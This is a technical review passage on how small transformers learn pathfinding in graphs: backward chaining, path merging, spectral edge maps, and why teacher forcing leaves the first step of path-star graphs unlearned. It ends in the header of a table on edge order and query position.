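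The main mechanism is backward chaining, which traces the path from the goal towards the start, one edge per layer. The ten-node example has the wrong shape for this model, since its root has three children, but it shows the steps:

1. In layer 1, the head copies the source of each edge to the position of its target, so the 7 in "2 7" now also holds 2. At the final position, where the model will predict the next node, the same head copies the goal, 7.
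2. In layer 2, the final position finds the edge that ends in 7 and copies its source, 2.
3. In layer 3, it finds the edge that ends in 2 and copies 8.
4. In layer 4, it finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies 4, the current node.

The final position now holds the whole route, and 8 is the node just after 4 on it. The head looks up edges in reverse, matching the end of an edge and copying its beginning. Brinkmann and colleagues call heads of this type deduction heads. The first layer prepares the edges, so a model with L layers can climb L − 1 edges, which is five here. On shorter paths, the later heads stop climbing. If the root is four edges from the goal, for example, the head in layer 6 does something else.

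Results from linear probes support the first step. The F1 score for reading the complete edge from the target's position rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00, a perfect score, after it. At the source's position the score reached only 0.19, because the causal mask hides the target, which comes later. The score for reading the goal from the path positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

For the climb itself, Brinkmann and colleagues used a causal test, causal scrubbing. If their account is right, the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal. In the example, that node is 8. One can then take another tree in which 8 is also two edges above the goal but the rest may differ, and insert that head's output into the first calculation. The prediction should hardly change. They measured the effect as:

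recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. A result of 1 means the swap did not raise the loss, and 0 means the model does no better than uniform guessing. A model that becomes confidently wrong can score below 0.

For paths of up to five edges, the swaps preserved close to 100% of performance. In this study, a head's output counts as explained if it can be swapped for output from a different tree that supposedly carries the same node. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map. But the test covers only the heads' contributions and leaves out the feed-forward networks between them, which made it intractable to read the later layers' weights directly.

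There is some evidence that models also use backward chaining from the goal on path-star graphs. Xu and colleagues measured how much of an eight-layer model's attention to edges went to the arm with the goal. With k arms, evenly spread attention gives a share of 1/k. In graphs G(k, 5), where training failed, the shares were close to 1/k, at 0.34 for three arms, 0.25 for four and 0.20 for five. In graphs G(k, 4), which include the ten-node example, the share was well above 1/k wherever the model had learned the task with three or more arms. With two arms, it stayed near one half even when the model succeeded. Backward chaining is unnecessary there, because a model can follow either arm and choose the other one if the goal is missing. These results are consistent with backward chaining, but they are only correlations.

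### Routes longer than the network is deep

A path in a 16-node tree can have far more than five edges, so a single climb from the goal is often too short. The model also climbs at other positions in the prompt, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These are tokens, such as commas, that carry no needed information, or whose information an earlier layer has copied elsewhere. At each register token, the model selects a node as a subgoal and climbs from there.

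Suppose that the separator after "4 8" picks node 2. It can climb to 8 and then to 4, since both edges come earlier in the list. Once the final position has climbed from 7 to 2, the two stretches overlap at 2. The final position can then copy the rest of the route in a single layer instead of climbing edge by edge. (The example is short enough for the model to manage without this.)

The causal mask prevents these positions from using the goal, so the choice of subgoal is largely a learned default. Position 36 picks node 6 most of the time, but picks another node if 6 has not yet appeared in the list or is a leaf. Many of these subpaths will be useless for a given goal, but computing them requires no additional layers.

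A probe recovered the expected subpaths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.8%. To test whether the model uses these subpaths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at those positions with vectors from other trees, in 10 runs of 1,000 examples. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five. On longer paths, it clearly lowered the score of the correct node relative to the alternative. The model therefore uses the subpaths when the first climb is too short. Its predictions did not depend entirely on them, which suggests that another mechanism is also involved.

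That mechanism is a heuristic in the last two layers. The heads there attend to every edge except those that leave the current node, with three effects:

- Each of these edges raises the score of its source.
- It also lowers the score of its target.
- Every node already on the path loses some of its score.

At node 4 in the example, nodes 8, 5 and 9 gain from their outgoing edges and lose nothing from their incoming edges, which don't count because they leave node 4. The leaves 7, 6 and 3 lose, while for 2, 10 and 1 the two effects cancel. This favours children of the current node that are not leaves. It doesn't help on a path-star graph, because 8, 5 and 9 come out equal.

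Avoiding leaves helps a great deal on the trees in this study. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, which leaves only two off the route, so most wrong turns lead straight to a leaf. On such a path, avoiding leaves works nearly as well as searching, so the 99.7% overall accuracy is weak evidence that the model finds long routes by search.

In the scrubbing test, backward chaining still describes the heads in the first four layers on paths longer than five edges, but swapping the outputs of the last two layers makes the model confidently wrong. When Brinkmann and colleagues left the contributions from edges and register tokens in those two layers untouched, they recovered most of the performance at every path length. The test doesn't show how much of this information comes from joined subpaths and how much from the heuristic.

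The analysis is also limited because the edge lists in these tests ran from the leaves up to the root, whereas the training lists were in random order. An edge's position in a leaf-to-root list roughly indicates its distance from the root, and a head could use that information. Preliminary checks of other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

### Reconstructing the computation without naming it first

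Causal scrubbing requires a guess about what each head does. Saparov and colleagues instead developed a method that first collects the attention operations that matter for a given input, and only then compares them with a known algorithm. An attention operation here is one position reading from one other position in one layer. The method has five stages:

1. Run the network on the input. Record the attention weights, the internal vectors and the score of the node it predicts.
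2. In the last layer, test every weight with which the final position reads from another position. Set the weight to 0, and in a separate run raise it to the largest weight in its row and rescale the row. If the predicted node's score falls by more than α = 0.4 in either run, the operation is important.
3. Test the weights in all earlier layers the same way. An operation there is important if changing it lowers the predicted node's score by more than α, or shifts the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than a limit that depends on κ₁ = 20.
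4. Find out what each important operation depends on. Replace one node label with an unused label, or set one position vector to zero. Keep the attention in earlier layers fixed and recompute the product of query and key. If it changes by more than √d/κ₂, where d is the length of the model's vectors and κ₂ = 10, the operation uses that label or position.
5. Connect the operations from the first layer upwards. At first each position contains only its own label and place in the prompt. An operation is explainable if the two positions it connects already contain everything it depends on, and the reading position then gains that information. Remove every operation that has no unbroken route to the output.

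Raising a weight can reveal a dependence that setting it to 0 would miss. In some layers, a position attended strongly to all the others except one, and the information came from that one. Its weight was already small, so setting it to 0 would change little.

The result is a computation graph, a diagram of what information each position passed to which others. One input of 128 tokens in a six-layer model requires testing about 82,000 weights before the fourth stage begins, so the method is practical only for small networks.

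### Joining stretches of route

The algorithm that Saparov and colleagues looked for in these diagrams is path merging. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and attention joins sets that overlap. The distance covered can then double at each layer. In an idealised version, the ten-node example takes three layers:

| After layer | Stretches on the arm to 7 | Stretches on the arm through 5 |
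|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4→8, 8→2, 2→7 | 4→5, 5→10, 10→6 |
| 2 | 4→8→2, 8→2→7 | 4→5→10, 5→10→6 |
| 3 | 4→8→2→7 | 4→5→10→6 |

The third arm develops in the same way. After layer 3, the final position can read that 4 leads to 7 through 8. The search may also run in reverse, with each position storing the nodes that can reach it. Backward chaining also reaches 8 in layer 3, so path merging saves no layers on such a short route. On a route of 16 edges, backward chaining from the goal alone would need 17 layers, while ideal path merging would need only five.

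Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 unseen inputs, 100 for each lookahead. Their models had six layers with one head each and had learned to predict only the next node. They counted an input as "explained" if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken chain of merges carried information from that node's token in the first layer to the final position in the last layer. Almost all inputs were explained in the models that had learned the task well. The method did not find the algorithm in a network with random weights.

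The control matters because a search for chains among thousands of operations might find some in any network. Even with the control, a network that learned a different algorithm might also pass. One that learned backward chaining probably would on short routes, since each step joins one edge to the stretch that the final position already holds. Inputs with a long lookahead are more informative. Six layers that each add at most one edge cannot cover 20 edges, so some of the merges on those inputs must join longer stretches.

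The merges were often not maximal. For instance, the network might extend a four-edge stretch by one edge when another four-edge stretch was available. Saparov and colleagues point out that training did not require maximal merges, because six layers were more than the model needed for the longest lookahead that fit in the prompt, and the training lookaheads were not matched to powers of two. The model therefore learned a looser procedure than the one in the table, and its reach falls short of what six doublings would give. This looser procedure may also explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 solved 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

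The analysis discards operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, so the network could use a heuristic alongside path merging without affecting the count, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. The standard for "explained" also concerns only nodes on the correct path, so meeting it is weaker evidence for their broader hypothesis that the network searches from all nodes at once.

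### Comparing edges on a map

Neither method can get far in two layers. Backward chaining would use one layer to assemble the edges and could then climb only one edge. Yet in *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in graphs of three to ten nodes, and the models reached 99.42% accuracy on unseen graphs. One-layer models failed. The graphs are undirected and may contain cycles, and the labels and the order of the edges change every time a graph appears. The models use a causal mask and 512-dimensional vectors.

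The explanation relies on a graph's spectrum, which is the list of eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix, L = D − A. Here A marks the edges, with zeros on the diagonal, and D is a diagonal matrix containing each node's number of edges. The Laplacian measures the roughness of a pattern of numbers assigned to the nodes. A pattern is smooth if linked nodes have similar numbers and rough if they have very different ones. The eigenvectors of L are a set of basic patterns, and the eigenvalue of each gives its roughness.

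The smoothest pattern has eigenvalue 0 and contains no information about distance. The next smoothest, the Fiedler vector, usually changes gradually from one side of the graph to the other, so nodes with similar values tend to be close together. A few of the smoothest patterns can serve as rough coordinates for the nodes.

Cohen and colleagues found that their models seem to map edges instead of nodes. The corresponding spectrum is that of the line graph, in which each original edge becomes a node and two nodes are linked if their original edges share a node. They also use a normalised Laplacian, which reduces the influence of nodes with many links.

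From this they derived an explicit algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the goal, picks the closest pair on the map, and moves along the edge at the current node. With two-way edges, the ten-node example falls within the range of their training graphs. Only one edge, 2–7, touches the goal. On a map from the two smoothest informative patterns, the distances are:

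| Current node | Edge to the next node on the route | Other edges |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4–8: 0.76 | 4–5 and 4–9: 1.59 each |
| 8 | 8–2: 0.14 | 8–4: 0.76 |
| 2 | 2–7: 0 | 2–8: 0.14 |

The units are arbitrary. The algorithm picks 8, then 2, then 7, without tracing the arm back from the goal, because the eigenvectors already encode distances across the whole graph. A single eigenvector would not be reliable, because the three arms are symmetrical and two of them can receive the same values.

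The models' attention is consistent with this. In the second layer, one head attends to the markers of edges at the current node and another to the markers of edges at the goal. In the four-head model, with attention scaled so that the strongest edge gets 1, the first head gave an average of 0.75 to edges at the current node and 0.029 to other edges. The second gave an average of 0.868 to edges at the goal and 0.036 to other edges.

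To test for the spectral map itself, Cohen and colleagues compared distances between the edge markers' vectors after the first layer with distances on the map. Over 10,000 graphs, the best cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) was between 0.91 and 0.93 for models with one, two or four heads, and 0.83 for models with eight. The researchers tried up to 20 coordinates for both the vectors and the map, so these are the highest values from many comparisons.

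They also had to average the distances over 100 shuffled and relabelled versions of each graph, because the model's representation of an edge can't reflect edges listed after it. But a single prompt gives the model only one order, so the map in that prompt may be much less accurate than the average.

Spectral Line Navigation alone found the shortest path in 99.32% of tests, almost exactly the model's accuracy. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs. Cohen and colleagues counted how many eigenvectors each graph needed, so the 99.32% is the algorithm's accuracy when the number is chosen to suit each graph, not when it is fixed. Two methods can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Khona and colleagues had further evidence for the simple rule they extracted from their memorised-graph model, since it reproduced most of that model's paths.

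"Explained" here means that the vectors correlate with a spectral map and that an algorithm using such a map solves the task. Cohen and colleagues did not patch the edge vectors to check whether moving an edge on the map changes the path. Another measure of closeness could give similar results, because in graphs this small, a first layer that recorded which edges meet and which share many neighbours would also place nearby edges close together. The correlation is good evidence that the vectors reflect distance, but weaker evidence that they follow the spectrum.

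One of Cohen and colleagues' predictions was correct. They expected models with vectors shorter than 45 numbers to fail, because the Laplacian of the line graph has a row for each edge and a ten-node graph can have 45 edges. Models with 64 numbers learned the task and models with 32 did not. The smaller models learned it when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but failed at 35. However, any method that gives each edge its own direction would need vectors of similar length, so this result does not distinguish the spectral method from the others.

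A model can learn a graph's edges without learning the distances between its nodes. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained models to memorise graphs of 60 nodes and name a neighbour of any given node. All the models named neighbours with at least 99.9% accuracy. The rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between the internal vectors was only 0.04 on chains and cycles, but 0.63 on small-world graphs, which combine local links with a few long-range ones. The task differs from finding paths in a prompt, but the result makes the correlation in the shortest-path models more interesting, because a network can represent every edge without it.

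The shortest-path models can't keep their map in fixed token vectors the way the networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues did with memorised graphs, so their first layer would have to build it from the edge list each time.

### Why the methods differ

The models differ in almost every respect that could influence the method they learn:

| | Backward chaining | Path merging | Spectral map |
|---|---|---|---|
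| What the model stores | The route up from the goal, plus subpaths from other nodes | Sets of reachable nodes | Approximate distances between edges |
| Reach | One more edge per layer, plus joined subpaths | Up to twice as far with each layer | The whole of a small graph |
| Training graphs | Trees with 16 nodes | Directed graphs without cycles, up to 41 nodes | Two-way graphs with 3 to 10 nodes |
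| Output | Path | Next node | Shortest path |
| Causal mask | Yes | No | Yes |
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Heads per layer | 1 | 1 | 1 to 8 |

The type of graph alone could explain much of the difference between the search methods. In a tree, each node has at most one parent, so a search backward from the goal never has to choose between parents. In the graphs of Saparov and colleagues, a node can have several parents, so a backward search has to keep track of a set of nodes. In a two-way graph, edges don't distinguish parents from children, so a search can't simply follow parents back from the goal. A map of distances works well there, but it is approximate. Cohen and colleagues' models made most of their errors where other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest one.

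Masking probably matters too. Without a mask, all positions can exchange information in both directions, which suits a method that grows sets at every position. With a mask, only the last few positions can use the goal, and the rest can only prepare subpaths that may be useful. The joining of subpaths in the tree model, which Brinkmann and colleagues also call path merging, looks like a limited version of what the unmasked models do. Saparov and colleagues also trained masked models but analysed the algorithm only in the unmasked ones.

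Depth is a more likely cause than the use of one head per layer, since a two-layer model has too few layers for a long climb. Having one head allows only one attention pattern per position and layer, which fits a climb of one edge at a time. But the tree model and the path-merging models both have one head and still seem to work differently. The one-head version of the shortest-path model also had vectors that matched the spectral map, so that method does not need several heads.

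Attention can more than double the reach of a search with each layer. In the simplified, unmasked model of Ye and colleagues, the reach can triple. Suppose that each position stores all nodes within k edges. Two positions up to 2k edges apart can have overlapping sets, and copying the other set extends the reach to 3k. Ye and colleagues trained such models with two and three layers, which were reliable for pairs of nodes up to 9 and 27 edges apart, respectively. Their graphs are undirected, and the input gives each node its complete row of the table of edges, so the model doesn't have to assemble edges from separate tokens.

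None of the three studies of models' internals tested a model on another study's graphs, so they can't show which of these factors determines the method a model uses. They show that training on correct answers can produce an internal search, at least on these graphs. On path-star graphs, this training often fails to produce one, although *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* reports success there when the model is trained to predict several future tokens at once.

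## The shortcut learned under teacher forcing

Path-star graphs became a standard test because models unexpectedly failed on them. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models to write the path to the goal. The models learned to follow an arm almost perfectly but chose the arm at random, even after training on 200,000 correct paths through graphs of the same shape. Bachmann and Nagarajan traced the failure to teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier nodes during training.

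### What edge lookup leaves unlearned

In the ten-node example, the model has to learn three predictions: 8, 2 and 7. Only the first depends on the goal, and the model can get the other two by edge lookup.

An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 labels has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, on each prediction and 13.8 over all three. Edge lookup cuts the loss on the last two predictions to almost zero. This leaves only a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, on the first prediction, where the model chooses among three arms.

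One simple operation has removed 92% of the loss. With d arms the remainder is ln d, however long the arms are.

The gradient from this remainder gives little guidance. When the goal is 7, training raises the score of 8 and lowers the scores of 5 and 9. When the goal is 6, it raises the score of 5 and lowers the scores of 8 and 9. Over many graphs these changes cancel out unless some signal inside the network already distinguishes the arm with the goal from the others, and edge lookup from the current node produces no such signal.

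Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that predicting the later nodes could have helped the model learn to find 8. To predict 2 without seeing 8, a model would have to find the edge that ends in the goal, 7, which is also the first step in tracing the route back to 8. Teacher forcing removes the need for this, since the model always sees 8 and can follow the edge from it to 2. They named this shortcut after Clever Hans, a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues to stop. The correct previous node serves as the cue during training.

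Edge lookup gives the right next node on every path-star graph if the previous node is right, so more training data would never contradict it. Many other shortcuts in machine learning rely on accidental patterns in the data and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### The original experiment

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested each model on graphs with the same number of arms and the same arm length as in training, so unfamiliar sizes could not explain a failure. They used three models:

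- GPT-Mini, a transformer with 12 layers, six heads per layer and vectors of 384 numbers, which they trained from scratch
- GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer that had already learned from ordinary text
- Mamba, a 12-layer recurrent model without attention, also trained from scratch

They trained the two smaller models for up to 500 passes through the data, in case success came late. On all but the largest graphs, the models eventually fitted the training data perfectly. They had therefore memorised the first steps that edge lookup could not supply, and this did not help with new graphs. The table gives the percentage of test graphs for which each model wrote the whole path correctly:

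| Graph | Guessing an arm | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(2, 5) | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| G(2, 20) | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| G(5, 5) | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| G(10, 5) | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |

To test for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the model a random child of the start node as the first step and let it write the rest. In the ten-node example, the model might receive 4 5 when the goal is 7. On the graphs in the table, the three models followed the chosen arm to its end 95.9% to 100% of the time. With ten arms, nine out of ten random choices lead away from the goal, so the models were clearly following edges whether or not they led to the goal.

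A high score on this test doesn't rule out planning, because a model that planned perfectly might also write 10 after 5, since no other edge leaves 5. The evidence against planning comes from the first step, where accuracy was also about 1/d. The behavioural test shows that the failure was not in the rest of the path. Neither result identifies the circuit behind the lookup, which researchers have studied separately by examining networks' internals.

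Other researchers have reproduced the failure with more data. Frydenlund trained six-layer transformers on two million examples for each of four graph shapes, reshuffling the edges on every pass. None of the 11 runs per shape learned the task. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) used eight million examples per shape, and standard next-token training again did no better than 1/d.

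A model can in principle memorise a fixed set of eight million examples. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) removed this possibility by generating new examples throughout training, 100 million in all. Models still couldn't learn the standard version of the task, even on graphs of nine nodes with only nine possible labels. Memorisation therefore can't be the main cause of the failure, although it explains how the original models reached perfect training accuracy.

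### Writing the path from the goal

The same models succeed if they write the path in reverse. For the ten-node example, the answer becomes 7 2 8 4. The first node is a copy of the goal, and the model can find each later node by looking up the only edge that ends in the current node, until the path reaches the start. The shortcut is now the same as the correct method.

On the four graphs in the table, accuracy with reversed paths was at least 99.7% for GPT-Mini, 99.6% for GPT-2 Large and 96.2% for Mamba. Frydenlund found that all 11 runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. These results show that the models can read a shuffled edge list, match labels and follow a long chain of edges, which rules out some simple explanations for the original failure.

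They don't show that the models can trace such a chain within their layers. Writing the path in reverse involves the same lookups, but the model outputs 2 and reads it back before it has to find 8. When it writes the path forwards, it has to make both lookups before it writes anything after 4.

Practice in one direction also does not necessarily carry over to the other. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained a model on ordinary sequences and copies with the tokens reversed. It scored 49% on a path-star task where guessing gives 50%, and a model trained without the reversed copies scored 50%. In a fully reversed sequence, the answer comes before the edge list, so these copies probably gave the model little practice in tracing a path from the goal.

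### Hiding the correct nodes

Bachmann and Nagarajan also kept the forward order but removed the information that makes the shortcut possible. In teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the correct nodes in the model's input, while the targets stay the same. If $ is the dummy token, training on the ten-node example raises this product:

p(8 | prompt) × p(2 | prompt, $) × p(7 | prompt, $ $)

The model no longer receives the 8, so it can't use it to look up the 2. It has to work out all three nodes from the edge list and the query. At test time, the model also receives dummy tokens instead of its own output. Other researchers had devised this method to make language models generate text faster.

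It worked only in some cases. These are the percentages of correct paths:

| Graph | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| G(2, 5) | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| G(2, 10) | 0 | 98.8 |
| G(2, 20) | 0 | 0 |
| G(5, 5) | 0 | 99.0 |
| G(10, 5) | 0 | 97.8 |
| G(20, 5) | 0 | 0 |

Mamba scored 0 on all six graphs. Guessing an arm and completing it would score above 0, but a model without the shortcut can't complete the arm it guesses. In most of these cases the model did not fit its training data either. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different network, which solved G(2, 5) but not G(5, 5) or G(2, 20).

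The successful runs suggest how the model learns the first step. On G(5, 5), GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, as expected if it learned to work backwards from the goal. Each node it learns to predict makes the one before it easier. In the ten-node example, 7 is already in the query, 2 takes one backward lookup, and 8 takes a second lookup that can build on the first.

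Teacherless training raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy on G(5, 5) from 19.4% to 99.0% with the same architecture and the same kind of graph. This is strong evidence that the training method caused the original failure, but weaker evidence about which feature of the method matters. Teacherless training removes the shortcut, but it also makes predicting each later node practice at tracing the route from the goal. Frydenlund has since argued that the practice is what matters, because small changes to the task can make the first step learnable while the shortcut remains available.

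### Twenty arms

GPT-Mini and Mamba failed on G(20, 5) for a different reason. They had not learned edge lookup, so their failure is not evidence about their ability to plan. This graph has 81 nodes and 80 edges, and guessing an arm would give 5% accuracy. Both models scored 0% on the forward path, on following a randomly chosen arm, and on the reversed path. Bachmann and Nagarajan report that the models had difficulty even fitting the training data on this graph.

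GPT-2 Large's results are harder to interpret. It reached 99.9% on the reversed path, so it could learn to look up edges in a list of this size. It scored 3.5% on the forward path, not far below chance, but 0% at following a random arm. The last two scores are hard to reconcile, because a model that writes complete paths 3.5% of the time must often be able to follow an arm. The clearest evidence for the shortcut therefore comes from graphs with two, five and ten arms.

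### A wrong turn at the start or many small errors

Bachmann and Nagarajan's models predicted the first step poorly even when the earlier tokens were correct, so they failed before any errors could accumulate. The better-known worry is that small errors accumulate over the course of an answer. If a model makes a mistake on each token with probability ε, the chance that an answer of L tokens contains no mistakes is about (1 − ε)^L. This argument relies on the model predicting each token well when the earlier tokens are correct.

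The accuracy figures also don't fit accumulated error. If accumulated error explained GPT-Mini's 49.8% on G(2, 5), the model would need an error rate of about 16% on each of the four nodes after the start. At that rate it would complete fewer than 4% of the paths in G(2, 20), which have 19 nodes after the start, but it completed 49.1%.

Bachmann and Nagarajan measured the accumulated error directly by supplying the correct first step and checking the rest of the path. GPT-Mini's accuracy hardly fell, even on G(2, 40). The chance of a mistake grew with each node, but mistakes were so rare that the effect stayed small.

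The two problems can occur separately and call for different remedies. A model that plans well but occasionally slips might recover if a checking program detects the error and backtracks. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program can supply a plan the model never learned. That claim is too strong for path-star graphs, where a program could reject each arm that ends at the wrong node and find the right one in at most d attempts. In a graph with several choices in a row, however, the number of possible routes multiplies at each choice, so repeated guessing soon becomes impractical.

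### The first step on its own

Learning the shortcut might leave the network's weights in a state from which the correct method is hard to reach. Or the shortcut might only leave the model with too little information to learn the first step, without doing any direct damage.

To decide between these explanations, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step. There was now no later node to look up, and the number of training examples stayed the same. If the shortcut had been blocking an otherwise easy task, accuracy should have risen. It did not:

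| Graph | Guessing an arm | First step alone |
|---|---|---|
| G(2, 5) | 50% | 50.2% |
| G(2, 20) | 50% | 50.4% |
| G(5, 5) | 20% | 18.9% |
| G(10, 5) | 10% | 10.4% |
| G(20, 5) | 5% | 4.5% |

Frydenlund ran the same test with smaller models on graphs with two to five arms, and all 44 runs failed, so the failure doesn't require the shortcut. On this evidence, the shortcut reduces the full task to the first step, which is hard to learn for some other reason.

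Models can sometimes learn the first step on its own. Saparov and colleagues' next-node models, most of which had no causal mask, learned to search on more varied graphs, and Xu and colleagues' models succeeded on some path-star graphs with slightly shorter arms. An explanation of the failure therefore has to show why it depends on the graphs and on how the model processes them.

### Too many combinations to try

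Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model has to discover a whole chain of operations at once. Suppose that at each stage, the network could find the current label in the edge list and copy the token k places before it, with ten possible values of k. In the ten-node example, the right value is 1, since the token before 7 is 2 and the token before the 2 in "8 2" is 8. In G(2, 20), getting from the goal to the first step takes 18 such lookups, so there are 10¹⁸ ways to choose the values of k.

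If one value is wrong, the chain ends at an unrelated node, and the final prediction is no better than if every value had been wrong. The loss therefore doesn't show which stage to change. With |C| candidate operations at each of l stages, Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that learning from the first step alone takes time at least proportional to |C|^l. If the model also had to predict the intermediate nodes, it could learn each operation separately.

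They describe this as a conceptual argument without a formal proof, and they list conditions under which it does not apply:

- The model may have learned the same task earlier, with the intermediate steps written out.
- It may have a tendency to use the same operation at every stage. Only |C| possibilities then remain, which in this example means ten.
- The arms may be very short, as in G(d, 3).
- The graph may have so few edges that the model can memorise where the answer appears for each order of the list.

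The second condition is a serious problem for the argument, because the correct method on a path-star graph repeats one operation. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this and concede that a network could combine lookups in parallel instead of learning a long sequence. The proposition may therefore apply less well to the graphs in the experiment than to tasks in which each stage needs a different operation.

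The assumption that partial success brings no benefit is also doubtful. A network that traced the arm correctly for one fifth of all edge orders and guessed on the rest would reach 60% accuracy on a two-arm graph, and the lower loss would favour further progress. A count of combinations that grows with path length also does not readily explain why models fail on arms as short as those in G(2, 5). There, the route back to the first step takes three lookups, or 1,000 combinations in the example above, although the set of operations that a real network could learn is unknown and surely larger than ten.

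The results of Noroozizadeh and colleagues are another reason for caution. Their models memorised the graphs and learned the first step from the loss on that step alone. Exponential search is a barrier only if the network has no easier way to represent the graph. The models in that experiment had one in their clustered token vectors, but it is not available when every prompt has new labels.

### Parity in a two-arm graph

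Hu and colleagues connect the first step to parity, a problem known to be difficult for gradient descent. The task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so someone who knows every bit except one still has to guess.

They turn a string into a path-star graph with two arms. The start node is 0 and its children are 1 and −1. The other nodes are 2 to n and −2 to −n, and the goal is n. Each bit determines how the arms continue from nodes i and −i:

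- If bit i is 0, both arms stay on their side, with edges i → i + 1 and −i → −(i + 1).
- If bit i is 1, the arms cross, with edges i → −(i + 1) and −i → i + 1.

For the string 101, n is 4 and the edges are as follows:

| Part of the graph | One arm | Other arm |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0 → 1 | 0 → −1 |
| First bit, 1 | 1 → −2 | −1 → 2 |
| Second bit, 0 | −2 → −3 | 2 → 3 |
| Third bit, 1 | −3 → 4 | 3 → −4 |

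The path to 4 is 0 1 −2 −3 4. It crosses sides twice, so it has to begin on the positive side to end there. In general, the first step is 1 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. A model that always picks the correct first step can therefore compute parity.

In experiments, gradient-based training has great difficulty learning parity on long strings, and researchers have conjectured that the data and computation needed grow exponentially with length. Parity becomes much easier if the model can write down a running result after each bit, which the reversed path lets it do. In the example, the reversed path is 4, −3, −2, 1, 0, and the sign changes whenever the path passes a 1 in the string. This fits the finding that models learn to write the path from the goal but can't predict the first step directly.

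However, the connection to parity is weakest for the shortest graphs. G(2, 5) encodes only three bits, or eight possible strings, while G(2, 20) encodes 18 bits, or 262,144 strings. Parity is known to be hard for long strings, so that difficulty can't explain why models fail on G(2, 5). Something else must add to the difficulty there, and random labels and shuffled edges are obvious candidates.

The theorem also shows only that a finished model for the first step would solve parity. It leaves open whether training on randomly labelled graphs is as hard as training on strings of bits, because the two kinds of data give the network different information. Frydenlund tested a related idea, that the first step is hard because the answer depends so strongly on a single token, the goal. The experiments gave it little support but were not conclusive, and Frydenlund regards the cause of the difficulty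 as an open question.

### What the failure means for next-token prediction

Despite this failure, next-token predictors can in principle represent plans, because by the chain rule of probability, any distribution over sequences is a product of next-token probabilities. A perfect next-token predictor for the ten-node example gives 8 a probability of 1 after 4. Frydenlund used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, to prove that a transformer with a causal mask can compute the correct path. The proof needs separate rules for connecting edges that come earlier and later in the list, which may be one reason the method is hard to learn.

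The training objective favours the correct arm, since a model that chose it would reduce the remaining loss from ln 3 to zero. Gradient descent nevertheless does not find this solution on new graphs. This is the most important finding of the original experiment. Critics of next-token prediction had mostly concentrated on errors during generation and assumed that training produces an accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task where it does not. Mamba failed in the same way, so attention alone can't be the cause.

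The experiment does not show that teacher forcing prevents planning in general. Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer transformer was also trained on correct paths, yet it learned to trace tree paths back from the goal before writing them. In a tree that branches repeatedly, unlike in a path-star graph, the model also needs the goal to choose later steps, so training on those steps can teach it part of what it needs for the first.

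Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that similar failures occur in ordinary writing. In their example, a hero's friend seems to turn traitor but later proves to be a double agent. An author has to plan this explanation before writing the betrayal. A model in training is given the betrayal and the backstory before it predicts the resolution, so it may learn to make endings fit earlier events without learning to plan those events. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this conjecture, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

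Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested three-digit addition, where the units digit of the sum is the easiest to calculate but is normally written last. GPT-Mini needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, and fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. The correct earlier digits may provide a shortcut here too, since a leading 1 in the sum of two single digits makes a small final digit more likely. But Bachmann and Nagarajan could not identify this shortcut as precisely as the one in the graphs. The experiment also shows only a difference in learning speed, which is much weaker evidence than a model that remains at chance after 500 passes through its data.

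## Changes to training and data that make the first step learnable

Small changes to the task or the training often let a transformer choose the right arm. Some block the Clever Hans shortcut, while others supply easier subproblems, such as finding the node just before the goal, that teach the model part of what it needs for the first step. Many changes, like teacherless training, do both, so experiments are most informative when they test a change that does only one.

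### Edge order, query position and extra goals

In 2024, Frydenlund changed how the prompt presents the graph and left the answer alone. The models were the same six-layer transformers with a causal mask that had failed on the standard task, again with 11 runs per configuration. Every arm had five nodes, and a run succeeded if the model wrote at least 95% of test paths correctly. Three features varied:

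- The edges came in random order, or arm by arm with only the order of the arms shuffled.
- The query came after the edge list or before it.
- Each graph came with one goal, or the same batch also contained that graph with a second goal and its path.

| Edge order | Query | Goals per graph | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
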